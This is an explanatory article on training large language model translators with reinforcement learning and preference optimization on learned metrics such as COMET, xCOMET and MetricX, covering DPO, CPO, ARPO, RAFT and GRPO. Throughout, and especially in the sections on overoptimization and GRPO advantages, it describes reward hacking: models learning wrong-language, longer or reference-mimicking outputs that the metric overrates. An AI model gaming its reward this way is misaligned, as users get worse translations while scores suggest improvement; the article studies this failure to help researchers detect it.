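# Reinforcement learning of large language model translators on COMET and quality-estimation rewards

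## What are COMET and quality-estimation scores, and why train a translator on them?

Large language models now translate well, and since 2024 researchers have tried to improve them further with reinforcement learning. The model translates a sentence, a second program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring translations more likely. The second program is usually a learned quality metric, a neural network that predicts how a human judge would rate a translation. The most common are COMET, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. Their developers built them to compare finished systems, but their errors matter more in training, because the model learns to produce more of any kind of output that the metric scores too generously.

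### No answer key

We can reward a model on a mathematics problem by comparing its final number with the known answer, and on a program by running its tests. Translation has no comparable check because the set of correct translations is large and usually unknown, as Freitag, Foster and colleagues observed in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). The common workaround is to compare the output with a reference, a translation nearly always written by a human. But a reference records one translator's choices. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" may refer to either man. If the target language forces a choice, the translator has to pick one, and an output that picks the other is just as faithful to the English.

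Human ratings are the standard for judging automatic scores, and they also supply the training data for learned metrics. In direct assessment (DA), an annotator gives each translation a single mark from 0 to 100. DA is quick, and the DA data from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, covers nearly 50 language pairs. WMT's competitions produce most of the public ratings. Some annotators mark more harshly than others, so researchers often convert the marks to z-scores, which measure how far each mark is from that annotator's average.

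Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is slower and more exact. Professional translators mark each faulty stretch of text, name the type of error and grade its severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a minor error adds 1 point, a major error 5, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment (typically a sentence), so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). The choice of method can change the rankings. For English–German at WMT 2020, the competition's own ratings put one of three human translations last among ten entries, while MQM ranked all three above every machine translation.

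MQM data are scarce, though, and cover only a few language pairs, so most metrics are trained largely on the noisier DA scores. The sign conventions for MQM scores also vary. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) notes that in the WMT 2022 data, the MQM scores from Google's annotators run from −25 to 0, while those from Unbabel, the company behind COMET, run up to 100.

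### Metrics that count shared text

The older automatic metrics measure overlap with the reference. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed measuring what proportion of the output's word sequences, one to four words long, also occur in the reference. BLEU averages the proportions for the four lengths and lowers the score if the output is too short. A variant, spBLEU, compares sequences of subword pieces from one shared tokenizer, which helps with languages that do not put spaces between words. Another metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters, so a wrong word ending lowers the score less than a wrong word does. Papers usually report all three on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

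Word overlap takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute, but it misses paraphrase. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) gives an example in which the reference reads "After the film screening and discussion about the recent scientific achievements" and a system produced "After watching the film and discussing the latest scientific breakthroughs". The translation is fine, but the only sequence of two or more words it shares with the reference is "the film", so BLEU gives it almost no credit. Overlap can also be high when a translation matches most of the reference but gets one word wrong that reverses the meaning.

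### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Learned metrics use a pretrained language model to turn text into vectors and a small network to turn those vectors into a score. Training reduces the gap between that score and a human rating. The metrics differ in what they take as input and in whose ratings they are trained on.

In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) used only the reference and the output. Human ratings were few, so they trained their model first on about 6.5 million synthetic sentence pairs, made by damaging or paraphrasing sentences from Wikipedia, and then on WMT ratings. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) added the source. Their model encodes the source, output and reference separately, computes how the output's vector differs from each of the other two, and predicts a rating from those differences. They trained versions on three kinds of judgement: rankings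 from DA, MQM scores, and how much editing a human needed to repair the output.

On English–German data from WMT 2019, BLEU had a correlation of 0.248 with human preferences between pairs of translations, and the best COMET version had 0.427. This means BLEU put about 62% of the pairs in the same order as people did, and COMET about 71%.

Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a reference. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) joined the source and its translation into one input so that the encoder could relate words across the two languages. They pretrained the model on 657,000 DA-rated translations, then adapted it to further DA and MQM data. In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) released much larger versions, XL with 3.5 billion parameters and XXL with 10.7 billion.

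*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) predicts errors as well as a score. It is trained to label each word piece of the output as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. It then computes a penalty from the error counts, e = minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical, and converts that to (25 − e)/25, or zero if e is 25 or more. One major error and two minor ones thus give 18/25, or 0.72. When a reference translation is available, the final score is a weighted sum of this figure (2/9) and three scores predicted directly from the source alone (1/9), the reference alone (1/3) and both together (1/3).

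Google's MetricX uses the MQM scale, on which 0 is best and 25 is worst. For *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model first on DA and then on a mixture of MQM and DA. They also added synthetic bad translations, such as fluent but unrelated sentences and translations with the end cut off, because earlier versions often failed to penalise them. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) removed the cap of 25 in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, because whole paragraphs can have more than 25 error points.

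| Metric | Input besides the output | Human ratings in the training data | Scale | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | reference | WMT ratings | no fixed range, higher is better | Sellam and colleagues |
| COMET (wmt22-comet-da) | source and reference | DA, 2017–2020 | 0 to 1, higher is better | Unbabel's *COMET* software page |
| COMETKiwi-XL and -XXL | source | over 940,000 ratings, mostly DA, 38 language pairs | 0 (random) to 1 (perfect) | Rei and colleagues |
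| xCOMET | source, reference or both | about 1 million DA and 176,000 MQM samples | 0 to 1, higher is better | Guerreiro and colleagues |
| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | DA, then MQM with some DA | 0 (best) to 25 (worst) | Juraska and colleagues |
| MetricX-25 | source, with or without reference | DA, then MQM and DA | from 0 (best) upwards, no cap | Juraska and colleagues |

COMET models from before 2022 predict z-scores, so their scores have no fixed range and cannot be compared with those from later models. Unbabel explains that scores from these older models are useful only for ranking translations.

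These predictions are more accurate for comparing whole systems than for comparing translations of a single sentence. For English–German, Juraska and colleagues report that MetricX-25 agrees with human judges about 86% of the time when it compares systems, averaged over many segments. On individual segments the figure is about 55%, by a related measure that also requires the metric to identify ties. The XXL version of COMETKiwi has a rank correlation with human scores of 0.44 on English–German segments and 0.33 on English–Telugu, where 1 would mean identical order. Reinforcement learning relies on the metrics where they are weakest, because it uses them to decide which of several translations of the same sentence to reinforce.

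A second weakness is that COMET metrics that take both source and reference rely mostly on the reference. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German–English, the average COMET score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with a wrong source, and to 0.428 with a wrong reference. Across the language pairs they tested, the reference mattered more than ten times as much as the source. Training on a COMET reward therefore moves a translator mainly towards the meaning of the reference, rather than its exact wording. QE uses no reference, so when it scores a bad translation highly against the source, there is no second comparison to lower the score.

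### From copying references to chasing scores

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual way to teach a language model to translate. It trains on pairs of a source *x* and a reference translation *y\**. The loss is the sum of −log p(*y\**ₜ | *x*, *y\**₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎) over the tokens (word pieces) of the reference, so it is low when the model gives high probability to each reference token, given the source and the reference tokens before it.

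SFT works, and nearly every study of metric rewards starts from a model already trained with some form of it. But SFT trains the model to copy the reference translation, including its mistakes, and gives no credit for an equally good paraphrase. Mistakes in references are common. In the MQM ratings by Freitag and colleagues, the human English–German translations averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 error points per segment. The two Chinese–English ones averaged 3.43 and 3.62, or about one major error every two segments. These were the official test references of a major competition, and translation pairs that researchers collect from the web are unlikely to have fewer errors.

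What SFT optimizes also differs from what users want. Shu and colleagues looked at the four translations that a conventionally trained model considered most probable for each sentence, and found an extremely low correlation between the model's ranking of them and the rankings by BLEU and BLEURT. If the metrics are even roughly right, such a model often has a better translation among its candidates than the one it ranks first.

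A metric can therefore serve as a reward. The translation model is the policy, p(*y* | *x*), a probability distribution over outputs *y* for a source *x*. Training aims to maximise the average of the metric's score, r(*x*, *y*), over outputs that the policy itself produces. These outputs don't have to match a reference token by token, and a translation better than the reference can in principle receive a higher reward than the reference would. With a QE reward, training needs only source-language text, without references. For MetricX, where lower scores are better, researchers commonly flip the sign or subtract the score from 25.

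He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used one of the simplest procedures. After supervised fine-tuning on 2 million translation pairs, the model produced eight translations for each of 85,000 source sentences. They kept the translation that an early quality-estimation version of COMET scored highest, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process. The average BLEURT score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 across four translation directions rose from 67.6 to 69.7 on a 0–100 scale. Other researchers use the scores to build preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse translation of the same source, or to update the model directly with an algorithm such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each output with the average of its group.

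### When the score stops meaning quality

A metric approximates human judgment imperfectly. Reward hacking means learning outputs that score well because of the metric's errors rather than because they are good translations. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The terms overlap, but a policy may learn a small hack early while its translations still improve on average. Overoptimization begins when the damage outweighs the gains. He et al. connect overoptimization to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

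They also saw this in practice when they applied the same procedure to a different starting model, the translation system NLLB, in four translation directions with little training data. The reward kept rising while average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4. Ordinary COMET, which was not the reward, rose slightly from 71.2 to 73.6, so anyone who checked only COMET would have concluded that the training had worked.

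### An early test with BLEURT

The question of hacking predates the use of large language models for translation. In 2021, Shu and colleagues asked whether training on BLEURT would improve translations or just raise their scores without improving them. They used conventional models that translated four languages into English. For each source sentence, the model generated ten candidates, BLEURT scored them, and the loss pushed the model to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest-scoring one by a set margin.

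BLEURT rose for all four language pairs. For Japanese–English, it rose from 0.154 to 0.202, while BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8. BLEU fell by a little over one point for both German–English and Russian–English, and hardly changed for Romanian–English.

A drop of eight BLEU points would normally suggest much worse translations, so crowd workers compared outputs from the old and new models to check. Over three languages, the BLEURT-trained models won more comparisons than they lost on coverage, meaning how much of the content survives (23% against 17%, with the rest ties). They won 24% and lost 22% on adequacy, or faithfulness of meaning, and were even on fluency. In Japanese–English, where BLEU had fallen sharply, the new model lost slightly more often than it won on adequacy, 29% to 26%.

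Each comparison covered at most 50 sentences, so the Japanese–English deficit amounts to only one or two sentences. The overall lead in coverage is about nine sentences out of 150, a gap that chance could easily produce. The judges also did not need to know the source language. Like BLEURT, they compared outputs with the reference, so both could miss an error that the reference does not reveal. The ratings do make a wholesale collapse into nonsense unlikely.

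The authors looked at 40 further translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had dropped. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They also found that BLEURT behaved oddly with rare words. Changing only a surname in a sentence could shift the score a lot.

The fall in BLEU does not by itself show hacking. The new Japanese–English model changed about 12 tokens per translation, in a test set whose sentences average 26 words. Rewriting on that scale removes matching word sequences whether the new wording is better or worse, so the low BLEU score is not evidence that the translations improved, either. He and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Yan and colleagues in which training on BLEURT led to a similar breakdown.

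## How does preference optimization use metric scores?

He and colleagues fine-tuned only on the best-scoring translations, but preference optimization also uses the poor ones. Researchers usually score several translations of each source sentence with the metric and pair the best with the worst. Training then makes the better translation more probable relative to the worse one. All the scoring happens before training begins, and training uses only which translation in each pair scored higher.

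### Turning a pair into a loss

Most of this work builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Earlier methods first fitted a reward model to people's choices and then trained the policy to earn a high reward, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. DPO skips the separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best possible policy for that penalised objective has a known form:

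p(*y* | *x*) ∝ p₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(r(*x*, *y*)/β)

Here p₀ is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives r = β log [p(*y* | *x*) / p₀(*y* | *x*)], plus a term that depends only on the source. A standard model of choices, the Bradley–Terry model, says that *y⁺* beats *y⁻* with probability σ(r(*x*, *y⁺*) − r(*x*, *y⁻*)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The term that depends on the source cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a loss that contains only the two models' probabilities:

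L(DPO) = −log σ( β log [p(*y⁺* | *x*) / p₀(*y⁺* | *x*)] − β log [p(*y⁻* | *x*) / p₀(*y⁻* | *x*)] )

The loss falls when the policy increases the probability of the preferred translation, relative to the starting model, by more than it increases that of the rejected one. Training resembles ordinary fine-tuning, but it runs both models, which doubles the memory and computation.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, removed the second model. They replaced p₀ with a uniform prior, which assigns every translation the same probability. The two p₀ terms then cancel, and the preference loss becomes

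L(prefer) = −log σ( β log p(*y⁺* | *x*) − β log p(*y⁻* | *x*) )

They justify the change with a bound. They set p₀ to an ideal policy that gives the preferred translation probability 1, rather than to the starting model. They then prove that the DPO loss under this policy, plus a constant, is never larger than the loss under the uniform prior, so reducing the loss under the uniform prior also limits the loss under the ideal policy. The proof is weak because the constant contains the logarithm of the probability that the ideal policy gives the rejected translation. That probability is 0, so the constant is infinite. The memory savings and the experimental results are better reasons to use the method.

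Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) then adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred translation:

L(CPO) = L(prefer) − log p(*y⁺* | *x*)

The loss needs both a preference term and a likelihood term. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the preferred translation has a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −25. With β = 0.1, the preference loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. If training lowers the log-probabilities to −40 and −50, the gap doubles and the preference loss falls to 0.31, although the model has become far less likely to produce the preferred translation. The likelihood term penalizes this change because it doubles from 20 to 40. Alone, it would be plain SFT and would ignore the rejected translation.

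Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) observed this failure in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*. When they trained TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter translator, with plain DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected translations fell.

### How ALMA-R got its pairs

Xu and colleagues tested CPO on ALMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter translator built on Llama 2. They took source sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with human translations into many languages. They used 2,009 sentences for each of ten translation directions, into and out of English for German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian.

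Each source sentence had three candidate translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4, and one by ALMA itself. Two QE models, the XXL version of COMETKiwi (KIWI-XXL) and the XXL version of xCOMET run without a reference, scored all three. The candidate with the highest average score became the preferred translation, the one with the lowest became the rejected translation, and the middle one was dropped. The training set had about 22,000 pairs, including some 2,000 judged by people, which made little difference to the results. Training took a single pass over the data and changed only 12 million added parameters. The resulting model is called ALMA-R.

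The rejected translation was often good, and such translations worked better than artificially damaged ones because a model learns little from avoiding mistakes it would never make. Creating rejected translations by deleting and swapping words in the preferred ones gave an average KIWI-XXL score of 83.13 for translation from English, against 85.74 with the natural pairs.

Xu and colleagues deliberately allowed a model's translation to be preferred over the human reference when the metrics scored it higher. For translations into English, KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's output above the reference 73% of the time, and xCOMET 60%. For translations out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%. The researchers concluded that many references are flawed, and gave the example of a Chinese sentence whose reference translation reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." The Chinese spells out that the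 CEP is the Provisional Electoral Council. ALMA and GPT-4 both kept this detail, but the reference left it out.

That example has another explanation. *X-ALMA* (2024), by Xu, Murray and colleagues, notes that all FLORES languages share the same English source sentences. So for translation into English, the "reference" is the original and the "source" is a translation of it. The Chinese translator probably expanded the abbreviation, so the original English now looks like a translation with an omission. This may partly explain why references score so much worse for translation into English than out of it. It also means some of the pairs taught ALMA-R to prefer a literal rendering of translated Chinese to natural English.

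### What CPO did to the scores

The table gives averages for translation from English on test sets from WMT 2021 and 2022. The COMET scores are from the reference-based version, which was not used to choose the pairs.

| Model | KIWI-XXL | xCOMET | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B | 82.66 | 92.76 | 87.00 | 31.87 |
| + SFT on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 87.07 | 30.90 |
| + DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 86.77 | 30.87 |
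| + CPO (ALMA-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 87.74 | 27.03 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 87.68 | 33.23 |

DPO did not improve on SFT's KIWI-XXL score. The conference slides by Xu and colleagues give 82.42 for both methods, while the full table in the paper gives 82.07 for DPO.

CPO's gain over DPO comes mostly from the likelihood term. For translation out of English, Xu and colleagues added that term to DPO, kept the starting model as the reference, and saw KIWI-XXL rise from 82.07 to 84.74. Replacing the reference with a uniform prior added only about one more point. Into English, the two versions scored almost the same, 82.42 with the starting model and 82.43 with the uniform prior. CPO's total gain was also smaller in that direction, where it raised ALMA from 81.50 to 82.43.

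ALMA-R's lead over GPT-4 drew attention in 2024, but that version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023 and is long obsolete. Researchers kept building on ALMA-R's training method. An entrant in WMT's 2024 competition applied the CPO loss to whole documents as well as sentences, and *X-ALMA* extended preference training to 50 languages. Many later translation models go further by generating and scoring new outputs during training.

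### Better translations or just better scores?

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and xCOMET scores to choose ALMA-R's training pairs, then used the same metrics to evaluate the resulting model. They asked whether this was a form of cheating and gave three answers.

They first rebuilt the pairs with only one of the two metrics. For translation from English, training on pairs selected with KIWI-XXL alone led to scores of 85.87 on KIWI-XXL and 93.97 on xCOMET, while pairs selected with xCOMET alone led to 85.43 and 94.09. The score on each metric was highest for the model trained on pairs selected with that metric, but by a small margin. This rules out an exploit peculiar to one metric but not one that both share, and they probably share many, since the same group developed both and trained them on much the same human ratings. Scores on BLEURT, which comes from a different group, also rose, by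 about one point from English and 0.8 into English. This is better evidence, although BLEURT was also trained on WMT ratings.

Their second answer is that CPO's gains are unlikely to be mere metric bias, because SFT and DPO used the same metric-chosen pairs and did not raise the metric's scores. They infer that it must be hard to raise the scores without truly improving the translations. This doesn't follow, because CPO could still have exploited the metric's bias where the other two methods did not. The premise is also shaky, since SFT on the preferred translations did raise scores for translation into English, from 81.50 to 81.99 on KIWI-XXL and from 86.74 to 88.40 on xCOMET.

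The third answer, a human test, is the strongest. Four bilingual speakers rated ALMA's and ALMA-R's translations of 400 Chinese–English examples from 0 to 6, with the two translations shown in random order. ALMA-R averaged 5.16 and ALMA 4.86. The reported win rates, 77.8% for ALMA-R and 62.5% for ALMA, count a tie as a win for both, so ALMA-R's translation was better in about 37% of cases and worse in about 22%. That gap is too wide to be due to chance.

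So CPO did improve Chinese–English translation, but the test was limited. Each example had only one rater, and Chinese–English was the direction into English where KIWI-XXL had risen most, by 2.8 points compared with less than one for each of the others. Nobody rated translations from English, where the metrics rose most overall and BLEU fell by almost five points. The raters also compared ALMA-R only with ALMA, so the test doesn't show whether CPO beat SFT or whether ALMA-R had really caught up with GPT-4.

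Agrawal and colleagues provide some evidence on the last point. They asked one professional linguist per language pair to rate five systems from 0 to 100 on 200 sentences from WMT 2023. For English–German, ALMA-R came fourth with 84.96, but the differences between systems were not significant. For Chinese–English, it came last with 66.02, while GPT-4 scored 79.12. On the earlier Chinese–English test set used by Xu and colleagues, ALMA-R and GPT-4 had been within half a point on both KIWI-XXL and xCOMET.

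One linguist's opinion is not decisive, and up to a quarter of the Chinese sentences were themselves faulty, which may have hurt smaller models more. But a 13-point gap is hard to reconcile with near-equal metric scores. Automatic metrics also disagreed on translation from English in WMT 2023, where ALMA-R had the best MetricX score and the worst chrF of all the systems that Agrawal and colleagues compared. A system's scores are generally suspect when the same metric was used to build it, a problem known as metric interference.

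### Where the candidates come from

A preference pair depends on the candidate translations as well as on the metric. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) repeated the ALMA-R experiment with different candidates. The table shows their CPO results for translation from English on WMT 2022, using pairs chosen by xCOMET score.

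| Candidates | xCOMET | COMETKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ALMA-13B before CPO) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| reference, GPT-4 and ALMA | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| GPT-4 and ALMA | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| all three, reference always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 |
| ALMA's own samples | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| ALMA's own samples, with tuned quality gap | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

With the original three candidates, the learned metrics rose and chrF fell, as in ALMA-R. When the researchers removed the human references, chrF rose instead, but two thirds of the gain on COMETKiwi disappeared. When the reference was always the preferred translation, the model scored worse than before training on all three metrics, including the one used to choose the pairs. SFT on the same references did not cause this decline and raised xCOMET to 92.35.

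This is probably because human and machine translations differ in many ways unrelated to quality. If the preferred translation is always human and the rejected one is always machine-generated, training can lower the preference term by making everything typical of machine translation less probable, including most of what the model does well.

Choosing preference pairs by chrF exposed the same problem. The reference overlaps completely with itself, so it was always the preferred translation. Training on these pairs with CPO lowered even chrF, from 58.53 to 45.32 for translation into English. Without the references among the candidates, chrF rose to 60.63.

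Sampling all the candidates from the model itself avoids the mismatch. The researchers drew 50 translations per source from ALMA, then chose a preferred one that scored at least as high as the model's usual output and a rejected one that scored no higher. They tried nine combinations of quality levels for the two. The best had preferred translations at about 105% of the usual score and rejected ones at about 90%. Results were worse when the rejected translations were very bad or very good, which fits the experiment with deleted words. The tuned version matched the three-candidate version on the learned metrics and lost almost no chrF. No people rated these outputs, so we know which recipes keep the metrics in agreement but not which produces the best translations.

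### Checking the metric against people first

Xu and colleagues chose their two metrics because both had agreed well with human judgement in earlier comparisons. Before building a dataset, Agrawal and colleagues ran their own comparison against the linguists' ratings of the five systems. They measured how well each metric's scores matched the ratings, and how often its highest-scored translation was the linguist's favourite or tied for favourite.

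The average of xCOMET-XL and xCOMET-XXL scores did best overall. Its rank correlation with the linguists' rankings was 0.33 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, and it picked one of their favourite translations 47% and 49% of the time, respectively. The metric combination used for ALMA-R had correlations of 0.27 and 0.38.

These figures are low. The linguist often gave several Chinese–English translations the same top mark, so picking one of the five at random would have found a top-rated translation about 40% of the time. Always picking Google Translate would have found one more than half the time, more often than any metric tested. The metrics could distinguish good translations from bad ones, but this task required them to choose among five good ones.

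The resulting dataset, MT-PREF, has 18,000 pairs in 18 directions. The candidate translations come from up to six systems and include no human references, and each pair contains the ones that xCOMET XL and XXL together rate best and worst. After CPO on these pairs, TowerInstruct-7B translated better from English on WMT 2023 by every measure, with COMET rising from 84.32 to 85.05 and chrF from 52.25 to 52.95. The same model trained on ALMA-R's pairs reached a similar COMET score, 84.89, but its chrF fell to 49.87 and its outputs became significantly longer.

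Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the model may have learned wordiness from GPT-4, which supplied about 45% of the preferred translations in ALMA-R's data. The preferred translations were longer on average than the rejected ones. Removal experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that the references were responsible instead, at least for low chrF. The score stayed low, at 46.82, when they removed GPT-4's translations, and recovered only when they removed the references. But they trained a different model, and length and word overlap are separate effects, so both explanations may be partly right.

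The choice of metric mattered less than the choice of candidates. When Agrawal and colleagues relabelled their own candidates with the ALMA-R combination of metrics, COMET fell by only 0.19 points and chrF by 0.08. Switching to ALMA-R's pairs lowered chrF by about two points, even when both datasets were the same size.

### Pairs that hardly differ

Two good translations of a sentence often share most of their words. Lowering the probability of the whole rejected translation therefore also lowers the probability of the words it shares with the preferred one, and the model drifts away from the style it was supposed to learn. *X-ALMA* calls this side effect over-rejection.

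The proposed remedy is Adaptive-Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO). It keeps the CPO loss but multiplies the rejected term by a weight τ between 0 and 1:

L(ARPO) = −log σ( β log p(*y⁺* | *x*) − τ β log p(*y⁻* | *x*) ) − log p(*y⁺* | *x*)

τ = min(e^(ηz) − 1, 1)

Here z is the absolute difference between the average log-probabilities per token of the two translations, and η is 1.5. If the two averages are equal, z and τ are 0 and the loss ignores the rejected translation. At z = 0.1, τ is about 0.16. From about z = 0.46 upwards, τ is 1 and the loss is the same as in CPO. Because z compares probabilities rather than words, two quite different translations also count as similar if their averages are equal.

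*X-ALMA* avoided using a metric to rank translations for its preference data because the same metrics would later be used to evaluate the model. The preferred translation was either the human reference or, for widely used languages, GPT-4o's revision of the model's own output. The rejected translation was always that output. This resembles the setup that failed in the experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, and standard methods did badly here too. In translation from English into a group of six languages that includes Finnish, Japanese and Chinese, SFT alone scored 26.5 BLEU. DPO reduced this to 0.7, which means the output was almost entirely useless. CPO reduced it to 22.2, and ARPO raised it to 27.8.

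The benefit is smaller on COMET, where the score was 90.1 after SFT, 90.2 after CPO and 90.6 after ARPO. ARPO seems better at preventing damage from preference training than at improving on SFT. Its results come from pairs in which the preferred translation is a reference or a revision, and it may matter less when the same model produces both translations.

### What fixed pairs prevent

A policy trained on fixed pairs can't search for new ways to exploit the metric, because the metric scores each candidate once, before training, and doesn't score the policy's later outputs. If the policy begins to copy the source or repeat a phrase that the metric overrates, no high score reinforces this. The output may still get worse, as it did with DPO in *X-ALMA*, but because of the loss rather than reward hacking.

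The model can still learn to exploit errors in the metric if they affect which candidates score highest. The best of 50 samples is more likely than the best of three to rank first because of a metric error, since more samples give more chances for one. Researchers can also repeat the process by sampling new candidates from the trained model, scoring them and training again. Each round then gives the model feedback on its latest behavior, which weakens the protection against exploits.

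Fixed pairs do not prevent the model from learning biases in the labels. If a metric regularly gives longer translations higher scores, the preferred translations will be longer on average and the model will learn to write more. The model also learns from any other consistent difference between preferred and rejected translations, such as one system's style or traits of human translation, even if the metric did not cause it.

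## How does online reinforcement learning turn a score into an update?

In online reinforcement learning, the model translates a batch of sentences, the metric scores the translations, and the training algorithm uses these scores to update the model before it translates the next batch. This lets the model improve beyond its first candidates, but training lacks the protection of fixed pairs because the metric keeps scoring the model's latest outputs.

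### Keeping the best of *k*

The simplest online method is Reward rAnked FineTuning (RAFT), which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, developed for chat models and image generators. The model generates *k* outputs for each source in a batch, a reward model scores them, and the model is then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one:

*y\** = the output with the highest r(*x*, *y*ⱼ) among *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ

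L(RAFT) = −log p(*y\** | *x*)

The loss is the same as in SFT, but the model's own best output replaces the human reference. He et al. applied this procedure to Llama 2 and NLLB in rounds of 1,024 source sentences.

RAFT generates, scores and trains in separate steps, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm when Dong and colleagues wrote, typically needs four. RAFT also uses only the ranking of the outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the metric runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Dong and colleagues add that researchers can read the selected outputs, which makes reward hacking easier to notice.

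Selecting the best of several outputs can quickly make a rare error common, though. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are in the wrong language and that the metric always scores these highest. If the best of every eight samples is kept for training, about 8% of the training examples (1 − 0.99⁸) will be in the wrong language. If the model then reproduces that rate, the next round of selection raises it to 47%, and the one after that to 99%. Real fine-tuning is slower and real metrics are less consistent, but He and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which outputs in the wrong language or of the wrong length stayed rare for much of the training and then surged.

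### GRPO, step by step

Unlike RAFT, which discards all but one output per source, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) learns from the whole group of outputs, including the poor ones. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems, and it has since become a common choice for translation.

GRPO is a simplified form of PPO. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares each output's score with that prediction. GRPO instead compares the score with the average for several outputs from the same source, which saves the memory and computation of the second network.

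For each source *x*, the current policy, p_old, generates a group of G outputs, and the metric gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Outputs that score above the average get a positive advantage, and those that score below it get a negative one. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so one wrong word also lowers the advantage of the correct words around it.

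The update then changes the token probabilities. Let ρᵢₜ be the probability that the policy being updated gives to token *t* of output *i*, divided by the probability that p_old gave it. Training maximises

J = average of min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where the average runs over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs. The last term is the KL penalty, with p₀ again as the starting model.

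The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε = 0.2 and a token's old probability is 0.50, the objective gives an incentive to raise that probability only up to 0.60 when the advantage is positive, and to lower it only down to 0.40 when the advantage is negative.

Clipping slows the policy's change but doesn't alter its direction. After each batch, the updated policy becomes the new p_old, and the limits move with it. A token whose probability starts at 1% and grows by a fifth with each batch passes 50% after 22 batches. Clipping has no effect on the first update on a batch, because the current policy and p_old are still identical and every ratio is 1. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the learning rate, rather than clipping, limited the change in their training.

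### A small lead becomes a large advantage

Suppose a model has to translate a sentence into German and produces four outputs. Three are acceptable German translations, and the fourth is a fluent Dutch translation that the metric overrates.

| Output | Score | Difference from mean (0.75) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.93 |
| German | 0.72 | −0.03 | −0.56 |
| German | 0.74 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
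| Dutch | 0.84 | +0.09 | +1.67 |

The standard deviation is about 0.054, so a lead of 0.10 over the best German output becomes a large advantage. The update makes the Dutch translation more likely and all three German ones less likely. RAFT would also have chosen the Dutch output, but it would not have directly lowered the probability of the German ones.

Metrics sometimes score a wrong translation above a correct one. For one Chinese–English sentence, He and colleagues found that an early QE version of COMET scored a correct English translation 2.84 and a German one 4.58.

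If all the gaps were ten times smaller, with scores of 0.750, 0.752, 0.754 and 0.764, the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller and the advantages would be the same. GRPO therefore amplifies the top-ranked output, however small its margin. There is no signal only when all the scores are equal, because every advantage is then zero. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this dampens the effect only when the scores are almost identical. *OR Else* (2026), a study of policy losses, notes that the advantages also depend on how the program computes the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared differences by three instead of four would lower the Dutch output's advantage to 1.45.

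Larger groups can reinforce a rare exploit more strongly. If one output scores higher than the rest and the rest all tie, its advantage is √(G − 1), whatever the size of the lead. That is 1.73 in a group of four and 2.65 in a group of eight. A larger group is also more likely to contain the exploit.

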